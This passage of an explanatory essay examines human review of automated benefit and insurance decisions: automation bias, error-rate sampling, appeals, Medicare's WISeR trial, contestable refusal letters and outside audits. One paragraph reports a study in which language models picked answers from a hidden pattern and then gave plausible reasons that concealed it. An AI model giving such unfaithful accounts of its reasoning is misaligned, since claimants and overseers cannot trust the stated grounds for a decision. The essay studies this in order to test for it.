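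Wilson and colleagues found much the same in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), with 528 people who screened job applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. They took part online and had no real vacancy to fill. A recruiter who has to work with the person she hires might take more care, but the Joint Research Centre's study of professionals gives little reason to expect this.

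Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got correct advice throughout and scored 84.9 per cent. The other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored 73.3 per cent. The trial was small, and the second group's advice was wrong unusually often, but one would expect so many errors to make the doctors more wary.

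People review a system's output better when they have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the county's software show wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records. A later study by Cheng and colleagues found that workers' decisions reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from the 20 per cent that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9 per cent.

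*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people alone did better than the AI and to hurt where the AI alone did better, which roughly matches the arithmetic above. An agency therefore needs to know how well its staff decide without the software before it can say what their review adds.

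The Swedish MASAI trial, which published its final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, supports aiming review at doubtful cases. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two methods of reading breast-screening X-rays. In one group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other, an AI system scored each examination for risk, and two radiologists read the high-risk ones while one read the rest. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light in the AI-supported group, compared with 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that the new method was no worse, and it did so while cutting the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent. At least one radiologist still read every examination, so the trial doesn't show what would happen without human review.

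### Software that frames a human decision

The experiments all concern people who see a machine's answer, but software can also influence a decision without giving an answer. The US Social Security Administration introduced the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) for the state examiners who decide disability benefit claims. eCAT leads the examiner through the analysis, with her answers determining which questions come next, and then produces a written explanation of the determination. It does not score the claimant or recommend a result.

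The questions follow five steps in the law:

1. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? If so, the claim fails.
2. Does she have a severe impairment? If not, the claim fails.
3. Does it meet or equal one on an official list? If so, the claim succeeds.
4. Can she still do her past work? If so, the claim fails.
5. Can she do other work? If so, the claim fails. Otherwise it succeeds.

Suppose a 58-year-old claimant who used to load lorries has moderate back pain and moderate depression, and the examiner records that the conditions are not severe. The claim ends at step two, and nobody asks whether the claimant can go back to that work. The law puts the steps in the same order, so the tool has made no mistake. But the examiner has decided the whole claim with an answer that may have felt preliminary.

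The agency designed eCAT to make sure that examiners consider every relevant policy, and a fixed sequence probably stops tired examiners from skipping steps. But small design choices could also skew decisions. If the screen required three typed paragraphs for an approval and two clicks for a refusal, examiners with a backlog would have a reason to refuse, and every refusal would still count as a human decision. A law that covers only who makes the decision would not require an agency to test for this, but the agency can do so by giving the same files to two random groups of examiners, one with the current screens and one with a different layout, and comparing the results.

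### Arranging review so that it works

One remedy for overreliance on software is to have the reviewer judge the case before seeing the software's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design with 199 people, along with two others that showed the AI's advice only after a wait or only on request. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an agency shouldn't choose between review screens by asking staff which they prefer.

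Judging first also keeps the reviewer in practice. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to find growths during colonoscopy. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found growths in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. If the effect is real, a reviewer who only checks a machine's answers will get worse at checking them.

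Judging every case afresh takes nearly as long as having no software, so the agency has to budget for that time. Otherwise, reviewers may sign off decisions without reading the files. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had signed off more than 300,000 refusals of payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software had picked out the claims. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas five minutes a case would have taken 25,000 hours. Cigna replied that the process only sped up payment for routine tests and treatments that patients had already received. Even so, nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and an agency that logs review times would soon notice reviews that short.

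The reviewer also needs evidence that the software did not use, and the authority to go and get it. A caseworker who sees only "residence: state-funded care" will confirm the refusal of the household on 2,200. One who can phone the family will learn that the daughter lives at home. (Utah's doctors, who judged prescription renewals on notes that the AI had taken, had the first kind of file.)

Rare errors are easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for objects such as tools. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. Reading a benefit file is a different skill, but a caseworker who has confirmed 99 correct decisions in a row is in a similar position.

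An agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in their queue, much as airports project false images of weapons into baggage scans. The planted cases must resemble the software's real mistakes, and someone must remove them before a letter goes out. If a team catches 40 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate is probably between 31 and 50 per cent. The agency should plant correct decisions too, and many more of them, because the difference between a reviewer who wrongly changes 1 per cent of them and one who wrongly changes 3 per cent is only 20 cases in 1,000.

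Agencies often track the override rate instead because it is easy to measure, but it can mislead on its own. In the arithmetic above, the reviewer who improves the results overrides 2,950 of 100,000 decisions, while the one who worsens them overrides 4,850. An agency that took frequent overrides as a sign of vigilance would praise the wrong reviewer. A rate near zero is also ambiguous, because the software could be excellent or the reviewer could be clicking "confirm" without checking.

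The override rate becomes useful when the agency also checks how the overrides turned out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. An average across all the judges would have hidden this difference.

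The reasons for overrides can also reveal gaps in the specification. If a dozen caseworkers override refusals because a family member is in a state-funded hospital, the specification is missing a rule for that situation. A lawyer should decide what the law requires, and a programmer should add the rule, so that the next family's outcome doesn't depend on which caseworker opens its file.

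## Finding wrong decisions after launch: appeals, samples and outside audits

Some wrong decisions will get past the tests and the reviewers. Most agencies find them by waiting for people to appeal. Appeals correct individual cases, but they are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong.

### Why appeals undercount errors

Suppose the agency refuses 30,000 households in a year, 3,000 of them wrongly. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the wrongly refused households and 1 per cent of the rightly refused households appeal, and that the appeal body decides every case correctly.

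| | Refused | Appeal | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 3,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Rightly refused | 27,000 | 270 | 0 |
| Total | 30,000 | 420 | 150 |

Appeals overturn only 0.5 per cent of the agency's refusals, and 36 per cent of appeals succeed. The agency can truthfully announce the first figure and a claimants' group the second, but neither is close to the real error rate of 10 per cent. The appeal statistics omit 2,850 wrongly refused households.

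The figures can also change without any change to the software. If a clearer letter persuades 10 per cent of the wrongly refused households to appeal, the share of refusals overturned doubles, and the agency looks worse because it improved its letter. An agency that treats few successful appeals as a sign of quality therefore has a reason to make appealing difficult.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about stopping disability benefits before a hearing, the two sides gave the US Supreme Court reversal rates ranging from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent, depending on which decisions they counted.

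Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people and some disabled people, shows the same spread today. About 33 million people are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, 7.7 per cent of the total. In the table, the last column is the product of the two before it.

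| | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Kaiser, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals, and nobody appealed about 3.6 million others. The share of refusals that were wrong would be about 9 per cent if every wrongly refused patient had appealed, and about 81 per cent if the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The real figure is probably between the two, but appeal data can't narrow it down. They also don't show that Kaiser makes fewer mistakes than the other insurers, because so few of its members appeal.

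A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence the insurer had. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later. That matters when judging the insurer's reviewers, but the patient waited for care either way.

The refusal rates that insurers report under new rules don't show how many refusals were wrong. Becker's *Where prior authorization stands* gives a 2025 refusal rate of 12 per cent for Medicare Advantage, based on public figures. Insurers reported the 2025 figures under a different rule from the 2024 figures, so the higher 2025 rate may not mean that refusals rose.

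### Deciding a random sample again

Re-adjudication means deciding a random sample of finished cases afresh to measure the error rate. If the agency in the example draws 400 of its 30,000 refusals, it should find about 40 errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate would be roughly 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,100 to 3,900 wrongly refused households. At two hours a case, the work takes 800 hours, or about five months for one caseworker, which is a small effort for an estimate that appeals cannot provide.

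The details of the method matter:

- Draw the sample from every refusal, including those for a missing document. Sample withdrawn claims separately, since some of those people gave up because the process was too hard.
- Hide the original decision, and mix in approved cases so that reviewers can't guess it.
- Let reviewers phone the household and collect new evidence, in case a record in the file is false.
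- Have another person check every case in which the new decision differs from the old one.

Allowing for reviewers' own mistakes is easy to skip, but leaving it out can distort the estimated error rate. Suppose reviewers miss 10 per cent of errors and wrongly reverse 3 per cent of correct refusals. If only 1 per cent of refusals are wrong, a sample of 400 contains four errors, and the reviewers will find three or four of them. They will also wrongly reverse about twelve correct refusals, so the agency will report an error rate near 4 per cent. The distortion is greater when the system makes fewer errors.

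When an appeal or a sample reveals an error, the agency should look for everyone else it affected. This is simple with a rule-based system. The agency can run the corrected program on all stored cases and list the households whose results change, without waiting for them to appeal. A corrected learned model gives new scores, but these don't settle who was overpaid, so staff may have to reopen files. A language-model system can reread the old files, but it may make new mistakes, so its changed answers need checking.

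### WISeR, a trial of prior authorisation

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required far fewer advance approvals than the private plans. It also reviews only a small percentage of claims before paying them, according to the Congressional Record (2026). In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, began a six-year trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). The trial runs in six states and covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS says it chose services prone to fraud or overuse.

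Six technology companies handle the requests with the help of AI. Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every refusal, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. Doctors can also skip the request, in which case a contractor reviews the claim after treatment and before payment.

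In this process, only a denied claim can be appealed, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment. A patient whose request is refused must therefore either have the treatment knowing that Medicare may not pay, or go without. Patients who can't risk the bill go without and have no claim to appeal, so appeals probably undercount errors even more here than in the private plans.

The contractors earn a share of the money their refusals save. For claims reviewed before payment, CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* starts from what Medicare would have paid for the refused service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for accuracy and speed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the trial's records, puts the contractors' share at up to 20 per cent. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from HEALTH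 CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the trial, puts it at up to 25 per cent. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

CMS replies that it audits decisions, cuts the pay of inaccurate contractors and can remove them. It also pays nothing for a refusal that a patient overturns on a claims appeal. But the records released to EFF show that a low quality score reduces payment by only 5 to 10 per cent. Take 100 wrongly refused treatments worth 1,000 dollars each, and suppose that ten patients have the treatment anyway and win their appeals while the rest give up. At a 20 per cent share and the full 10 per cent penalty, leaving the discount aside, the contractor still earns

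90 × 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 16,200 dollars.

It would have earned nothing by approving all 100. The threat of removal may restrain a contractor more than the penalty does, but only if the audits find the errors.

The records cover roughly the first three months. Two contractors together refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the promised response time was 72 hours. Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, told CMS a month before launch that it would approve every request until its software was ready, so a low refusal rate there would not measure the quality of its decisions.

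The best evidence on the trial's effect is a research letter by Neprash and Barnett, published in October 2026 and summarised in HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). They compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. Steroid injections in the spine fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the earlier level, and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that services that needed no approval did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the trial caused the fall.

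Neprash says the data can't yet show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, so it isn't clear whether the fall is good news. Reviewing a random sample of refusals would answer part of the question, but it would miss people whose treatment stopped without a refusal. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove ten hours in all, over two trips, for one injection. His clinic then wanted him back to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. If he misses his next injection, there will be no decision to review. Independent clinicians would also have to contact patients whose treatment stopped and find out why.

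CMS's audits could supply some of this evidence. Members of Congress have asked when CMS will release the audits, according to Healthcare Dive. CMS plans to add more services, but it would be wiser to publish the error rates for refusals first.

### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

Better sampling measures errors, but a person who is refused wants her own case corrected. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with officials, companies and advocates, recommends ways to build government systems whose decisions people can contest. It starts from the ways a decision can go wrong: the data about the person may be false, the program may misstate the law, or an official may misread a recommendation. A useful refusal letter lets the person check for each of these errors.

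For the household on 2,200 whose daughter lives at home but whose file says otherwise, the letter might contain:

| Part of the letter | Example | What the household can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Your benefit stops on 1 June; a computer program applied the rule | That there is a decision to contest |
| Facts and their source | Income 2,200, from payroll; daughter in state-funded care, from a register dated 3 May | That the register is out of date |
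| Rule or main factors | Income is 1,500 or more, and the disabled member lives in state-funded care | A misreading of the law |
| Route to correction | Phone this number by 30 May; a letter from your doctor with her address is enough | How to get the benefit back |

A letter which said only "you do not meet the eligibility criteria" would be true of the program's result and useless to the family.

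Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), American constitutional law has required a hearing before a state ends someone's welfare payments. New York had been offering a full hearing only afterwards, and the Supreme Court ruled against this because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting. The recipient must be told the reasons and have a chance to answer them in person, and an impartial official must decide on the evidence and state the grounds. The hearing must also suit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard" (quoted in Landau et al.).

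In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of further safeguards and the cost to the government. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't say much about the risk of error or the value of further safeguards.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the courts applied these principles to a formula. Idaho gave adults with developmental disabilities individual budgets for their care, and from about 2011 many of these budgets dropped sharply. The state did not explain why in its notices. When lawyers asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets on the basis of such notices. By then the plaintiffs' experts had examined the formula and its data, and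 learned that the state had thrown out most of its records as incomplete or implausible before fitting the formula to the rest. In 2016 the trial court held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, and ordered the state to repair it and test it regularly.

Idaho's case shows why a good letter isn't enough. No family could have discovered from its own file that the formula was based on a bad sample. Discovering this took experts, a court order and lawyers acting for thousands of people.

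People in the EU can also get the reasons for an automated decision through data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about ten euros a month because she failed an automated credit check. The GDPR, whose Article 22 restricts decisions of this kind, also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might satisfy this duty, but handing over a complex formula doesn't, since few people could use it.

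If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access. Austria could not keep a general rule that trade secrets normally justify refusing the request. The families in Idaho needed years of litigation to overcome the same objection.

### Reasons from a rule, a score and a language model

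The three techniques produce very different raw material for such a letter.

A rule-based system can record each condition it applied and the value it used. This trace is a complete account of how the program reached its result, and someone with a calculator can check it. The trace doesn't show that a rule is lawful, but it may help a reader see that a rule is unlawful. For example, a Robodebt letter that showed the income averaging would have given a welfare lawyer grounds for appeal.

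A learned model combines many inputs into a score. Software can estimate how much each input contributed, but different methods may rank the inputs differently. A statement of what would have changed the score is easier to use, provided the change makes sense. "You would have passed if you had lived at your address for two more years" is accurate but gives the applicant nothing to correct unless the address history is wrong. A score is also not a legal ground for ending a benefit. If a model selects a household for review and the review finds undeclared income, the letter should give the income as the reason and include the evidence for it.

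A language model writes fluent reasons in the form a claimant expects, but they may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions too, and defended the choice with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. Those models are old, but an agency can easily test a new one for the same weakness. If a refusal letter says that the household's income was too high, the agency can lower the income in a copy of the file and run the case again. If the result is still a refusal although the household would now qualify, something other than the income caused it.

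Landau and colleagues add that a contestable system must be able to reproduce a decision when somebody challenges it, which requires records of the version and the inputs. This is possible years later with a stored copy of a rule engine, but not with a language model that the supplier has withdrawn. In that case, an appeal body should judge the original evidence against the law and give the model's reasons no special weight.

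### Checking the reasons with a solver

Even a clear letter may give a reason that doesn't support the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a tool to detect this, whatever kind of system made the decision. They tried it on CalFresh, California's food assistance programme, in four steps:

1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translated the state's eligibility regulations into logical rules, each with a citation.
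2. The same model translated the reason in the agency's notice into the same vocabulary.
3. The tool added the facts of the case and the stated outcome.
4. A solver checked whether all of these could be true together. If they could not, it listed a small set of provisions involved in the conflict.

The sample was 50 published appeal decisions, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The researchers reconstructed the notices from these decisions because they did not have the original files. They made a contradictory copy of each case by reversing the outcome and keeping the reason. In one case, a man lost his benefits because his income was too high. In the copy, his benefits were approved, and the stated reason was still that his income was too high.

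The solver distinguished sound cases from contradictory ones with a reported accuracy of 97.7 per cent. Its score was perfect for everything except student status, where it was 90 per cent. It did less well at naming the right provision, with F1 scores ranging from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. An F1 score has a maximum of 1 and falls when a tool misses the right provision or lists wrong ones beside it.

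These results show that the translation and the solver work on plain contradictions, but not how often real notices are unlawful, since the researchers planted every contradiction themselves. Few agencies approve a claim because the income is too high. They are more likely to give a sensible-looking reason that applies the wrong limit. The hearing record in the man's case contains two income limits for a single person, 1,354 dollars and 2,082 dollars, for different routes into the programme. His income of 2,678.41 dollars exceeded both. For someone with an income of 1,700 dollars, the choice of limit would decide the case, and a tool given the wrong limit would certify the wrong notice.

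Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla note that a consistent explanation doesn't prove a decision was correct, because the facts behind it may be false. The tool would be most useful inside an agency, as a quick check before it sends letters. A harder trial would mix original notices that judges had found defective with sound ones.

### South Africa's distress grant

In South Africa, the automated checks for the Social Relief of Distress grant and the appeal route shared the same fault. The grant began in 2020 as emergency help for adults with almost no income, and by 2025 it paid 370 rand a month, about 20 US dollars. People applied online, and each month the social security agency checked them against government databases and their bank records. Anyone who had received more than 624 rand failed the means test.

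The bank check could treat almost any deposit as income. If a brother sends 700 rand towards a funeral, the applicant looks too well off to qualify that month. The program would correctly compare the amount with the income limit, but it would be wrong to count the money as income. Only the applicant can explain what the deposit was for.

But the rules did not let her submit new evidence on appeal. The appeal considered the same information that had led to the refusal, so it would tend to end in another refusal. In the arithmetic at the start, this puts the number of successful appeals near zero, so an agency with such a process could report that hardly any of its refusals were wrong.

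The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found much of the scheme unconstitutional. It found that online-only applications shut out people without a phone, data or the skill to use them. The database and bank checks excluded people who were entitled to the grant, partly because the regulations defined income so broadly. The court also found that the limits on appeal evidence were unfair, and that the government had let inflation reduce the real value of both the grant and the income threshold. It ordered the government to plan increases in both.

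The government applied for leave to appeal in early 2025. In South African law, such an application normally suspends an order until the appeal process ends, so the applicants' victory did not by itself change the monthly bank check for anyone. Meanwhile, phoning a random sample of refused applicants about each deposit could have shown both sides how many people the check wrongly excluded.

### What outside auditors can establish

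Agencies may not want to run such a sample, or others may not trust the result if they do. An outside auditor can run it instead, but the access she is given limits what she can find.

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What she can't |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Wrong results for invented people; results that change with an irrelevant fact | Which line or record is at fault; how many real people it hurts |
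| Code or model | For written rules, whether they match the law on every possible input | Whether the records are true; what staff do with the output |
| Case files | The share of real decisions that are wrong, and for whom | The effect on people who never applied |

Output-only audits have the great advantage of not needing the cooperation of whoever runs the system. The Pennsylvania audit of a benefits website found serious errors without access to the code. This approach works when the public can use the system, but outsiders cannot, for example, submit 70,000 invented claims to a fraud model.

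Code is most useful to an auditor when people wrote the rules. With a learned model, the auditor also needs the training data, as in Idaho. With a language model, the surrounding code mainly shows the instructions and the permitted actions. Case files are the most useful evidence for all three kinds of system, because they contain the agency's data and its staff's work. Only a review of finished cases showed that most of the fraud findings in Michigan's MiDAS system were wrong. Because the files contain private information, the auditor must be bound to keep it confidential, as financial auditors already are.

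The risk that fraudsters will learn how to escape detection, which is the usual objection to access, is a fair reason to withhold some information but a bad reason to hide an eligibility rule. If a model flags cash withdrawals above a certain figure, a dishonest claimant who knows the figure can withdraw slightly less, and the agency loses a useful signal. But someone who knows that the income limit is 1,500 can exploit it only by earning less or lying about her income, and the limit is already public in the law.

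An agency that wants to withhold details of its system from the public should explain how someone could use each one to cheat. This test will justify withholding exact thresholds and some inputs, but not error rates, including those for each group. The agency can still give the withheld details to an auditor, a regulator or a court, which is how the EU Court dealt with trade secrets.

Auditors have to publish their findings in a form that others can check. When a watchdog reports only that it has seen confidential data and is reassured, as happened with nationality in the British model for benefit advances, claimants have to trust the watchdog as well as the agency it is checking. Publishing the sample size, method and error count would let outsiders calculate the confidence interval for the error rate without revealing any fraud indicators.
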